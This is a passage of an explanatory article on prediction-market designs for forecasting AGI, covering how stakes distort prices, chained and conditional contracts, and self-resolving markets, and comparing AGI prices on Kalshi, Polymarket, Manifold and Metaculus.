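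But the price now depends on what AGI would do to the fund. Hanson noted that the choice of asset makes no difference *unless* its performance is correlated with the event. If *s* is the fund's value with AGI divided by its value without, and *a* is the trader's value ratio for dollars, someone who believes the chance is *p* will pay up to

*q* = *pas* / (*pas* + 1 − *p*)

units for the Yes claim. With a belief of 30% and a value ratio of 1, she will pay 0.56 units if AGI would triple the fund's value and only 0.18 if AGI would halve it.

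The two distortions can also cancel out. Suppose all of a trader's wealth is in the fund, and the value of an extra dollar to her falls in proportion to her wealth. If AGI triples the fund, a dollar is worth a third as much to her, so *as* equals 1 and her limit is 0.30 units, the same as her belief. For very long questions, Hanson suggested using a fund that holds a share of all the world's assets, which would come close to cancelling the distortions for people who live off their investments. The same fund would make the distortion worse for someone who depends on a salary. If AGI tripled the fund but also took her job, making a dollar worth twice as much to her, she would pay up to 0.72 units for a claim she thinks has a 30% chance.

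Running a cash market beside a fund market would show how traders expect AGI to affect share values. If Yes cost 25 cents in the cash market and 0.40 units in the fund market, the odds would be 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. The second odds are double the first, which implies that traders expect the fund to be worth about twice as much with AGI as without it. The probability of AGI would still be uncertain, because the value ratio affects both prices. Hanson also noted this limit, remarking that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it.

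Hanson has made an AI bet of this type with Fox, who describes it in *Bets on an Extreme Future*. They bet on whether the first AGI to dominate will be based on copies of human brains. The loser will owe what $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 at the start of the bet is then worth. Both outcomes involve AGI, so a fall in the value of money would affect both bettors in much the same way. This avoids much of the distortion, but the bet gives no information about when AGI will arrive.

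No major venue runs an AGI market staked in shares. When the LessWrong user janpro raised the idea, one participant recalled that Kalshi hoped to offer such markets but expected the regulatory obstacles to be even harder than for cash ones. Srinivasan (2026), in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin*, reported that Kalshi's clearing house said in November 2026 it would accept US government debt as collateral from traders. This could let traders keep earning interest on their collateral, but it does not change what a contract pays.

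The closest working example is Long Bets, a site for public wagers, where the stakes go into an investment fund and the winner's chosen charity gets the proceeds. Each side puts up the same amount, at least $200, according to *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), and half the investment income goes to the foundation that runs the site. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor used the site to bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029.

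That charge matters more the longer the bet lasts. If investments earn 5% a year, $200 in an ordinary charitable fund grows to $326 in ten years, while the winner's charity on Long Bets would receive about $512. A bettor therefore needs to be at least 64% sure of winning. Over 30 years the ordinary fund would reach $864 and the Long Bets payout only $839, so even someone certain to win would raise more for charity by using the ordinary fund. These figures leave out the $50 prediction fee that *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* mentions.

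### Land, computing power and donations

Hanson's method could also split a plot of land or a claim on 1,000 hours of computing time. Both might stay valuable even if dollars do not, because AGI cannot easily make more land and would need computers to run. Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all pay in currency, so none has tried this for AGI.

Such payouts could easily overcorrect. If an hour of computing would be four times as useful to a trader after AGI, a trader who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving would be willing to buy Yes at prices up to 63%. If new chips made today's computing time nearly worthless, the price would instead be far too low. An ideal payout would be equally useful whether or not AGI arrived, but nobody can know in advance which payout that is.

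Hanson has suggested betting on a catastrophe by trading tickets to a survival shelter. Fox points out that a ticket has value only if shelters help, its owner can reach one in time and the people inside still honour it. Shelters would not help against an AI that killed everyone, so tickets would have no value in that scenario.

Donations keep their value only if they arrive early enough. Manifold let users give their winnings to charity, but only after a market had paid out. Grilo's payment to PauseAI reached the charity before the event, when someone expecting the event would think it could do the most good. It was still a prepaid bet, with the same risk of default.

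### Netting and borrowing

A venue can free part of a trader's stake when her contracts cannot all lose. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* describes how Polymarket does this in some events with several mutually exclusive outcomes, by letting traders convert No contracts. For example, an event might have three outcomes: the first AGI announcement comes in 2027, in 2028, or "later or never". A sceptic buys No on 2027 for 88 cents and No on 2028 for 85 cents, or $1.73 in all. At least one must win, so she can convert the pair into $1 in cash and a Yes contract on "later or never". Her stake falls to 73 cents, and nobody can force her to sell, because she has paid for the remaining contract in full.

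The logic of conversion could also apply to Kalshi's overlapping AGI deadlines, though not to Polymarket's stand-alone contract on OpenAI. A Yes contract on a later date and a No contract on an earlier one always pay at least $1 together, so the exchange could safely release that dollar immediately to a trader who holds both. Traders would then have more reason to correct inconsistent prices across deadlines, though fees could still wipe out a small profit.

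Borrowing frees more money but adds risk. In September 2026 Kalshi's clearing house asked the CFTC to let a few large traders post less than full collateral, according to Tupikova (2026), *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*. The New Republic's *Kalshi Begs Trump Administration for Even More Power* reports that Kalshi intends this for contracts with distant deadlines and would charge more as expiry approached. CoinGape's *Kalshi Seeks CFTC Approval to Offer Margin Trading on Event Contracts* reports that the plan covers commercial events but excludes "mention" markets, which pay if someone says a particular word. A contract on an AGI announcement could arguably fall into either category.

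Small traders would probably not benefit. In December the CFTC proposed limiting retail customers who deal directly with such clearing houses to fully collateralised trades, according to UA.News' *US regulator proposes protections for prediction market clients*. Senators John Hickenlooper and Jack Reed had asked for a complete ban in May, warning in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) that even small price movements could lead to forced sales.

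The jump after Jensen Huang's remark in March shows how that could happen. Suppose a trader had bought No on Polymarket's 2026 contract at 85 cents, using 17 cents of her own and 68 cents of borrowed money. When Yes rose to 30 cents, her contract was worth 70 cents, only 2 cents more than her debt. The lender would have demanded more cash or sold her position, and in such a thin market the sale could have pushed Yes higher. No was back at 86 cents by 18 May, but if the lender had sold at 70 cents, she would already have lost 15 of her 17 cents. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) cites earlier work which found that adjusting collateral requirements as risk changes can close positions that would have recovered.

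Polymarket users can already borrow against their positions through outside services. One of these, Gondor, first lent against single positions and in July announced loans against whole portfolios, according to The Block's *Gondor v1 to let users borrow against their entire Polymarket portfolio* (2026). Borrowers can use the money to buy more contracts and pledge those as collateral too. It is not known whether anyone has done this with an AGI contract.

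The lender's greatest danger is a sudden resolution. If OpenAI announced AGI while No stood at 88 cents, the contract would fall to almost nothing at once. A trader who had put up 18 cents and borrowed the rest would leave the lender about 70 cents short. *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies losses larger than the collateral as a general risk of such trading. In tests on Polymarket data that *Axient* (2026) summarises, a staged halt to trading reduced forced sales in the final hour but not the lenders' losses from the last price jump.

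Gondor limits the danger by gradually lowering the amount it will lend against a position, reaching zero before the market's scheduled end, as Blockworks Research's *Leverage in Predictions Markets* explains. This suits an election, whose date is known, but a company could announce AGI years before a contract's deadline, while lending limits were still generous. To be safe, a lender would have to make the buyer of No put up nearly all of the 88 cents, so borrowing would help sceptics least, and they have the most money tied up.

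## Designs that settle before AGI arrives

Interest and loans make a long wait cheaper but don't shorten it. Other designs pay traders sooner by settling bets on something observable before AGI arrives, such as next year's price, a nearer milestone or a well-informed forecaster's opinion.

### Chains of one-year contracts

A venue that wants a price on AGI arriving before 2030, as decided by a stated test, can list three one-year contracts instead of one three-year contract. At the end of 2027, the first contract pays the 2028 contract's price at that time. At the end of 2028, the second pays the 2029 contract's price. The 2029 contract pays $1 if a system has passed the test by the end of that year and nothing otherwise. If a system passes earlier, the contract then running pays $1 and the chain ends.

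Say a trader buys 1,000 contracts in January 2027 and renews her bet each year.

| Contract | She pays | It pays | Result on 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30¢ | 36¢ | +$60 |
| 2028 | 36¢ | 25¢ | −$110 |
| 2029 | 25¢ | $1, because a system passes | +$750 |

Her total profit is $700, the same as on 1,000 three-year contracts bought at 30 cents. The prices in between always cancel out:

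(*q*₂ − *q*₁) + (*q*₃ − *q*₂) + (*Y* − *q*₃) = *Y* − *q*₁,

where the *q*s are the three purchase prices and *Y* is the final payout.

The chain lets her stop at the end of 2027, when she has $360 in cash and can put it elsewhere. In the discussion under *Higher-order forecasts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, one participant objected that an ordinary market already allows this, because traders can sell before the deadline. That is true in a busy market, but in a thin one, selling 1,000 contracts would push the price down, while the chain pays her the full 36 cents on each. Each matching No contract pays its holder the other 64 cents, so the venue takes no risk.

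Freeing a trader's money each year narrows the no-trade band but doesn't remove the bias that lockup causes. At a 4.5% return elsewhere, the band is about 4 points wide for a one-year contract, compared with 12 for a three-year one. Suppose every trader is certain that no system will pass. In January 2029 they would pay at most 95.7 cents for No, so Yes could stay at 4.3 cents. In January 2028, No would be a claim on that 95.7 cents a year later and worth only 91.6 cents, so Yes could stay at 8.4. In January 2027, Yes could stay at 12.4 cents, the same limit as for a single three-year contract. A commenter on *Iterative Prediction Markets*, a blog post proposing such chains, raised this problem, saying that traders would expect the price of No to rise slowly every year.

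The post itself suggested a different payout, based on whether the next market leans towards Yes or No 30 days after it opens. The same commenter illustrated the problem with a market on whether a die will land on six. Everyone expects the next market to lean towards No, so the price of every market before the last falls to 0% instead of reflecting the one-in-six chance. A 30% chance of AGI would be lost in the same way. To avoid this, each contract has to pay an amount equal to the next market's price.

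The usual objection to chains is that traders predict each other instead of AGI. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 40% chance but expects an uneventful year to lower next December's price to 25 cents. She should sell at 30 cents, which pushes the price away from her own belief. The objection is weaker for a trader willing to renew her bet every year, because her profit depends only on the first price and on whether AGI arrives. Such patient traders keep prices tied to the chance of AGI. But the design is meant to attract impatient traders, who have no reason to think beyond December.

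Manipulation is also easier. Suppose the 2028 contract trades through the logarithmic market maker described earlier, where spending about $206 raises the price from 14% to 30%. If a trader holds 5,000 of the 2027 contracts and makes that purchase on the day they settle, those contracts would pay $800 more. Averaging the price over a month would make this more expensive, because the trader would have to keep buying as others pushed the price back down.

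A chain of contracts also doesn't correct for a change in the value of money after AGI. Suppose traders believe AGI has a 40% chance of arriving, and that a dollar will be worth half as much to them if it does. The last contract will then cost 25 cents instead of 40, and traders in the earlier contracts will correctly forecast that 25-cent price. If traders expect money to be worthless after AGI, every contract in the chain will be worth nothing.

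### Conditional markets

A conditional contract counts only if another event happens; otherwise, the venue refunds all stakes. This lets traders split a distant question into whether a nearby milestone will happen and what would follow if it did.

The milestone might be a score from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete half the time, with length defined by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose three contracts trade in January 2027:

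- A system reaches 100 hours by the end of 2027: 40 cents.
- AGI arrives before 2031, if a system reaches 100 hours in time: 60 cents.
- AGI arrives before 2031, if none does: 25 cents.

Someone who buys the second contract gets her 60 cents back if no system reaches 100 hours. Her expected profit is the chance of the milestone multiplied by the difference between her conditional probability and the price. She therefore breaks even when the price equals her probability of AGI *given* the milestone, however likely she thinks the milestone is. The overall probability is

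0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.39.

If an ordinary contract on AGI before 2031 were priced at 45 cents, the four prices would be inconsistent. A trader could assemble the equivalent of a Yes contract from the other three for 39 cents, buy an ordinary No for 55 cents, and be guaranteed $1. But she might wait four years for her 6-cent profit, a return of about 1.6% a year, so lockup can keep the prices inconsistent.

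Only the milestone contract is certain to settle in 2027. One of the two conditional contracts is refunded, and the other becomes an ordinary bet on AGI before 2031. A venue could settle everything in 2027 by making the remaining contract pay the market price of an AGI contract at the end of that year, but this would bring back the weaknesses of a chain.

Traders put little effort into pricing contracts that depend on unlikely conditions. If a milestone has a 5% chance of happening, a trader who corrects a 10-cent error in the price of a contract conditional on it earns an expected half a cent per contract, and the trader's stake is tied up until the condition is decided.

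*More Combinatorial Arbitrage Networks*, a proposal on Manifold, would link many such questions. In a combinatorial market, traders bet on combinations of events and a formula keeps all the prices consistent. The proposal splits the time until a technology arrives into two stages, before and after a preliminary milestone. A trader who knows only about the second stage could bet on it alone, and the formula would update the forecast date of AGI. One open question is how to divide up the possible dates without leaving too few traders for each option. Ten milestone years and ten possible delays make 100 combinations. The $571,000 traded in Kalshi's whole OpenAI series would come to $5,710 for each if split evenly among them.

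### Why a conditional price is not an effect

At the prices above, AGI looks 35 points more likely if a system reaches 100 hours. This doesn't mean reaching 100 hours would *cause* a 35-point rise, because faster chips or a research breakthrough could make both events more likely. A laboratory might also meet the condition by training a system narrowly on METR's kind of task, without bringing AGI much closer.

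The mistake can make a helpful policy look harmful. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. Forecasters might predict more COVID-19 deaths if a government imposes a mandate, even if they are sure that masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying.

A law to slow AI research could produce the same pattern. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast. The law has a 50% chance of passing if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. It would cut the chance of AGI before 2031 from 80% to 60% in the fast case and from 10% to 5% in the slow one. Accurate conditional prices would be 50 cents with the law and 23 cents without it. A legislator who took the difference between those prices as the law's effect would conclude that the law more than doubles the chance of AGI, although it lowers that chance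 in both cases.

Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. Legislators care about that question, but nobody can observe the answer for a policy that wasn't adopted, so no ordinary market can settle it.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs to observe the event. It works like this:

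1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with what she knows, and reports a new probability. Nobody takes part twice.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody can tell who will be last.
3. The final report takes the place of the real outcome. The market scores everyone else against it, except for the last few people.
4. Those last few people receive a flat fee.

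If someone changes the probability from *q*₀ to *q* and the final report is *r*, her payment is proportional to

*r* · ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

If a participant raises the probability of AGI from 20% to 30%, with $1,000 at stake for each unit of score, she earns $82 if the final report is 40% and loses $80 if it is 10%. The same market can also run as an exchange where a Yes contract pays 40 cents if the final report is 40%.

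A person who reports near the end could try to move the final report towards her own number, because later participants treat her report as evidence. The flat fee removes her incentive to try. People who report earlier have less influence on the final report, because everyone after them adds new information.

The number of later reports needed depends on how accurate people's clues are. If everyone has a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, a bound derived by Srinivasan and colleagues implies that 45 later reports are enough to keep the gap between a person's belief and the final report she expects below one percentage point. The number rises to 149 if the clues are right 60% of the time, and to 461 if they are right 55% of the time. Clues about AGI are probably weak, and Polymarket's 2026 contract had attracted only 504 traders by mid-June.

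Under certain assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. Participants must be rational and indifferent to risk, and they must all know this about each other. They must start from the same beliefs and differ only in their private clues. Those clues must be independent of each other given the true answer, and each must provide some evidence about the answer without settling it.

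These assumptions fit AGI badly. Believers and sceptics read the same public evidence and disagree about what it means, so they don't start from the same beliefs. Their clues also overlap. If 50 people have seen the same METR chart, the market may count it as 50 pieces of evidence. An AI lab employee who has seen an unreleased system may also have a clue strong enough to settle the question.

Participants could undermine the market by coordinating, even where the assumptions hold. If everyone expects everyone else to repeat the current probability, each person does best by repeating it too. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that almost everyone then earns nothing, which is less than they would earn by reporting honestly. However, someone who would need a week of research to improve the forecast may still prefer to earn nothing. If each report were scored against the report a fixed even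 number of steps later, participants could earn unlimited sums by alternating between 0% and 100%. Scoring everyone against the same final report prevents this.

The equilibrium also protects only against individuals acting alone. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 20 cents, then uses extra accounts to push the probability to 90%. If the market ends there, she makes $700 whether or not AGI ever arrives. Enforcing one report per person would therefore matter far more than on an ordinary exchange.

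Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with enough trusted people could place them at the end. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial of a similar idea on questions unrelated to AI. The organisers paid forecasters for predicting the conclusions a researcher would reach after 45 minutes on a question. Forecasters did not know which questions she would pick, so they had a reason to work on all of them. With the same design, an expert who could investigate only 10 claims about AGI could give forecasters a reason to work on 100.

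### Paying people to predict another group

Reciprocal scoring splits forecasters with good records into two groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested a version of this on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes by predicting the real outcomes. A second competed by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. In a third, the prizes went to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

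| Prize depended on | People | Error of best guess | Error across full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The first two groups did equally well on their best guesses, and both clearly beat the third. Those predicting the real outcome did slightly better across the full range of estimates, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.03).

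This is good evidence that people work harder when someone will score their forecasts, even against other forecasts, but weaker evidence that they would do so on questions about AGI. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the experiment was closer to scoring people against a trusted substitute for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. The superforecasters could win prizes for matching the real outcomes, which gave both groups a fixed target that they would lack on a question about AGI in 2040.

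The second study had two groups predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and almost 317,000 had been reported by late September. In a later survey, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

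AGI forecasters could also agree without doing any work, by copying the forecast Metaculus publishes. A forecaster who knew a laboratory's secrets would do best to ignore them if the other group was unlikely to find out. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information, and forecasters who care about their reputations. These measures would do more to discourage copying than to encourage forecasters to use secret information.

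*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nevertheless recommends the method for questions about human survival, where feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find.

### Betting on an indicator

The simplest way to settle early is to bet on a number that someone will publish on a known date. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 248 traders on 16 June 2026 and included these prices:

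| By the end of 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| An AI system scores at least 80% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems | 98.9% |
| METR's measured task length exceeds 20 hours | 96% |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta raise capital spending by at least 30% | 87% |

These contracts settle within a year, and judging them takes little more than looking up a figure. They can also go out of date quickly. The best score on that FrontierMath tier was 18.8% when the market's creator wrote the rules in December 2025. Six months later traders were almost certain the score would pass 80%, so forecasters could learn little more from the contract.

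A measurement can become unreliable before it reaches a contract's threshold. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A contract on 20 hours is therefore partly a bet on what METR will publish. Spending is easier to measure but less closely tied to AGI. One trader noted that Google's and Meta's spending plans would be enough to settle the spending contract if both companies kept to them. Such plans reflect what executives expect from AI, but are little evidence of what it can do. Revenue has a similar weakness, because a company can earn a lot from narrow products.

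Forecasting AGI from an indicator also requires the probability of AGI if the milestone is reached, which the indicator's price does not give. In the METR example, reaching 100 hours raised the chance of AGI from 39% to 60%. If the two conditional prices had been 40 and 38 cents, the milestone would have been almost useless as an indicator, however accurately traders had priced it. The conditional prices measure how useful an indicator is, but traders can only test them by waiting for AGI.

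Traders in a small Manifold market have estimated this gap, giving a 76% chance that Metaculus's AGI test is too weak. The market's creator worried that a rigid system, unable to develop truly new abilities, might pass. If the traders are right and a system has a 50% chance of passing by some date, the chance of one passing and satisfying the creator would be 12%. The true chance of AGI by then could still be higher, because a system might be AGI and fail the test's robotics task.

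### What people have tried on AI

Of these designs, only indicator markets are in regular use for AI. A full chain of yearly AGI contracts remains a proposal, but the same Manifold market on 2026 contains something close to a single link. One answer pays if Metaculus's estimated date for AGI is before 2030 at any time during 2026. In late December 2025, the estimate was May 2033. Because a brief dip would be enough, the answer's price is not a forecast of where the estimate will end up.

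Manifold's poll-based markets roughly resemble self-resolving markets, since later opinion settles them. One asks whether AGI and superintelligence will arrive within six months of each other. According to Manifold, monthly user polls that don't define AGI decide both dates, and a third of respondents already thought "weak" AGI existed when the market opened. The polls lack the scoring that is meant to reward honest answers. The mechanism designed by Srinivasan and colleagues has not been tried on AGI questions, and they call for empirical tests of it. Karger and colleagues did not ask about AGI in either of their studies.

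Kalshi and Polymarket chose to pay interest instead, which needs no new kind of contract. Even this remedy has little field evidence. Maresca noted in February 2026 that no market lasting more than about a year and a half had run from start to finish since the payments began. His simulated markets, in which the true probability is known, would be an inexpensive way to compare a chain of contracts with a single long one.

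## How market prices compare with reputation-based forecasts

Metaculus already avoids several of the problems that those designs try to fix, because its forecasters stake no money. But a forecaster who improves her estimate for the 2030s gets no credit until the question resolves, so she may prefer to work on next month's election. Comparing Metaculus with the markets could still show how much the markets' faults matter, if the questions match.

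### The figures side by side

Metaculus has two main questions on AGI. The easier one is about when a single system will be "weakly general", which requires passing a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam, an old video game and a Turing test. The harder one is about the first general AI system, which must assemble a model Ferrari, average at least 90% on a broad academic exam with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

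The table sets these questions beside the markets. A dash means that no figure is on record.

| Venue and event | Deadline | Early 2026 | Nearest to mid-2026 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2030 | 40% (January), 42% (early February) | 44% (undated) | – |
| Kalshi: any company announces AGI | Before 2030 | 57% (28 March) | 71% (undated) | – |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2026 | 9% | 12–13% (mid-June) | 504 |
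| Manifold: someone creates and announces AGI | Before 2029 | 24% (7 February) | 29% (18 April) | 249 |
| Manifold: "AGI When?" | None | Average year 2036–2038 (early March) | Average year 2046 (9 May) | About 1,100 |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | None | – | Median 23 August 2028 (26 July) | About 1,800 |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | None | Median 2033 | Median October 2032 (26 July) | About 1,900 |

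The latest figures are from July, so the table cannot show how OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September affected the forecasts.

Articles have also misdescribed two of the early figures. The contract pays on an announcement, but TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports Kalshi's 40% as the chance of OpenAI "achieving AGI". PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (2026) does the same with the 42% and has traders "betting big" on it, although little money had gone into the contract.

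A median date alone doesn't give the probability of AGI by some other deadline. TechBullion also reports that Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, almost the same as the 24% that Manifold showed in February for AGI before 2029. The match may be a coincidence, since Metaculus requires robotics while Manifold's moderators have a good deal of discretion. "By 2029" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year.

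### Where the questions match

Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts on an AGI announcement by OpenAI, and their prices have stayed close when the deadlines were the same. Early in 2025, the price for an announcement that year was 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. The Information reported prices of 11% to 15% on the two venues for the following year. For an announcement before 2027, Solflare's undated copy of the Kalshi contract shows 15%, and Polymarket's price was 14% on 18 May 2026.

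Traders can push these two prices together by buying Yes where it is cheaper and No on the other venue, as long as both venues judge the announcement the same way. Nobody can do this between Manifold and Kalshi, because Manifold's mana doesn't convert into dollars.

Manifold's price for a similar event was nevertheless in the same range. Its market on whether OpenAI would claim AGI in 2025 fell from 23% to 15% when one trader bet Ṁ500 on No, according to Manifold. A claim by a top executive was enough to resolve the market to Yes, so the event was, if anything, slightly more likely than the one on Polymarket. Play-money and real-money prices may have differed by only a few points before the bet. The bet widened the gap to around ten points, though its exact date is unknown and the real-money prices may have been falling too.

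Around 20 November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim AGI by the end of the year. If a claim was equally likely every day, a 1% chance over those 41 days is equivalent to about 9% over a year. Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave 11% to 15% on a similar question for the following year, although their contracts covered only OpenAI.

Lockup could account for much of this difference. Suppose every trader agrees with the 9% and could earn 4.5% elsewhere. On a one-year contract that pays no interest, none of them would buy No until Yes cost more than about 13 cents. A price of 11 or 12 cents would therefore be consistent with the Metaculus forecast, and only the top of the range would need another explanation. Rounding also matters because a displayed 1% could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is 4% to 13% over a year. The comparison gives no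 good reason to think the two groups disagreed about OpenAI.

### Taking one disagreement apart

The gaps are much larger when the questions differ. Solflare's undated copy of Kalshi's series shows a 71% chance that some company will announce AGI before 2030, while Manifold gave a 29% chance on 18 April that AGI would arrive before 2029. A reader who overlooked the difference between the questions could conclude that people betting real money are far more confident about AGI than people betting mana.

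Some of the 42 points disappear once the deadlines and dates are closer.

| Comparison | Kalshi: any company announces | Manifold: AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quoted | 71% (before 2030) | 29% (before 2029) | 42 points |
| Same deadline | 64% (before 2029) | 29% | 35 points |
| Same deadline, copies three weeks apart | 56% (before 2029, 28 March) | 29% | 27 points |

The March figure, from PredictMarketCap, is the best available match but an imperfect one. It dates from a few days after Jensen Huang's remark about AGI, so it may have been temporarily high.

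The remaining 27-point gap could come entirely from how the two markets define the event. Manifold's market requires a system that its moderators accept as AGI, while Kalshi's requires only that a company say it has one. Suppose Kalshi's traders also put the chance of a system that Manifold's moderators would accept at 29%, and think its arrival would have a 90% chance of leading to an announcement that meets Kalshi's rules. That accounts for 26 points of Kalshi's price of 56. The other 30 must come from the 71% of cases in which no such system arrives, so traders would have to expect a premature claim in 42% of those cases.

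A 42% chance of a premature claim could be reasonable, since the contract covers every established company in the world for almost three years, but it may be too high, because even the remarks by OpenAI's president in September probably fell short of the contract's rules. Someone who put the chance at only 20% would price the contract at about 40 cents. The possibility of a premature claim would then explain 11 points of the 27-point gap, leaving 16 unexplained.

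The bid-ask spread on Kalshi can explain a few percentage points of the gap, about 1.5 if the spread is 3 cents and 4.5 if it is 9 cents. A display error could explain more. In June, one tracker showed a 46% chance that any company would achieve AGI before 2031. If that figure was right, most of the original gap had either never existed or had since closed.

The no-trade band is narrow on Kalshi and may be very wide on Manifold. At the 3.25% interest that Kalshi was paying in February, a trader who could earn 4.5% elsewhere would not trade at 56 cents if she put the probability anywhere from about 54% to 58%. Without the interest, the range would be 50% to 63%. Mana earns no interest, and a Manifold trader who can make 10% a year on shorter bets would not trade at the 29% price if she put the probability anywhere from 8% to 38%. Free loans narrow this range but don't eliminate it.

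Correcting for lockup may widen the gap between Kalshi and Manifold rather than close it. Lockup tends to push prices towards 50%, so Kalshi traders may believe the probability is higher than 56%, and Manifold traders may believe it is lower than 29%.

The value ratio has the opposite effect. An announcement changes the value of a dollar only slightly. At the ratio of 0.92 in the earlier example, a price of 56 cents implies a belief of 58%. If Manifold's traders think mana will matter half as much after AGI, their 29% implies a belief of 45%, and the gap between the two markets shrinks from 27 points to 13. Nobody has measured how much traders would value mana with or without AGI, and many may never have thought about it.

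These amounts cannot be added, because changing the assumption about premature claims changes how much is left for everything else. But ordinary assumptions about the event are enough to explain the gap, so it is weak evidence that Kalshi's traders expect AGI sooner than Manifold's.

The difference to explain is even smaller for the contract on OpenAI alone. Solflare's copy of the contract shows 26% for an announcement before 2028 and 44% before 2030, which suggests about 35% before 2029, or 6 points above Manifold's 29%. The Manifold page shows what appears to be a trading pool of about Ṁ1,000. If the pool opened at even odds, one bet of Ṁ95 would raise the price from 29% to 35%. One trader in that market bet Ṁ10 to correct the price against another one, and commented "Arb", short for arbitrage.

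### Which way the forecasts moved

Comparing how each venue's forecasts change over time avoids some of these difficulties, since a venue's definition of AGI affects its old and new forecasts alike. Users of both Metaculus and Manifold became more sceptical during 2025 and slightly less so in 2026.

Early in 2025, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was about mid-2030, with the middle half of forecasts between the end of 2026 and March 2039. The median moved almost three years later over 2025, reaching May 2033 by late December, and by 26 July 2026 it was slightly earlier, at October 2032. The delay during 2025 is hard to reconcile with a TechBullion article, written when the median was 2033, which says the shortening of AGI forecasts "is accelerating". The article compares 2033 with the much later dates forecast in 2020, which leaves out the reversal in between.

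Manifold's price for AGI before 2029 fell much further, from 57% early in 2025 to 52% on 10 April and 24% the following February. The passage of time alone would have lowered the price from 52% to only about 43%. In early 2025, Metaculus's distribution implied a 25% to 50% chance of AGI before 2029, so Manifold's price was clearly higher, but a year later the two were almost equal.

Manifold's traders may have reacted more strongly to the same news. But the loss of the market's creator also gave them a reason unrelated to AI to become more pessimistic, while the test in Metaculus's question stayed the same. The convergence therefore doesn't show that one crowd learned from the other.

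Prices on Kalshi also rose in the first half of 2026. The contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 went from 40% in January to 42% in early February and 44% in the undated copy. The increase is larger than it looks, because three months without news would have lowered the January price to about 38%. On Manifold, the average year in "AGI When?" moved later, from 2036 to 2046, but a few large bets in a thin market probably caused most of that change.

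The missing prices after September matter because the launch of Astra could have pushed the venues apart. Greg Brockman's remarks might have doubled the price of an announcement contract without moving the Metaculus forecast at all, since the Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a model car. The wider gap would have come from differences between the questions rather than disagreement among the forecasters.

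Share prices are a poor substitute. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies whose shares rose were those most dependent on OpenAI, and that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year. Investors could believe both claims without expecting anything unusual from AGI. Basil Halperin told her about a survey he had helped run, in which most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Someone with that view could still, without contradiction, pay 70 cents for a contract on an announcement.

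### Does money make forecasts better?

Researchers have compared real-money markets with reputation-based forecasts on events that resolve quickly, and real money has not shown a consistent advantage. These comparisons therefore give readers no clear reason to trust market prices over Metaculus forecasts if the two differed on the same AGI question.

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared the real-money exchange TradeSports with the play-money site NewsFutures on 208 American football games. The two were about equally accurate, and both did better than almost all of the nearly 2,000 people in a forecasting contest on the same games. The paper suggests that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but in a play-money market traders can become rich only by having been right before, so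 good forecasters gain influence. The second effect is weaker on Manifold, where users have been able to buy mana with dollars.

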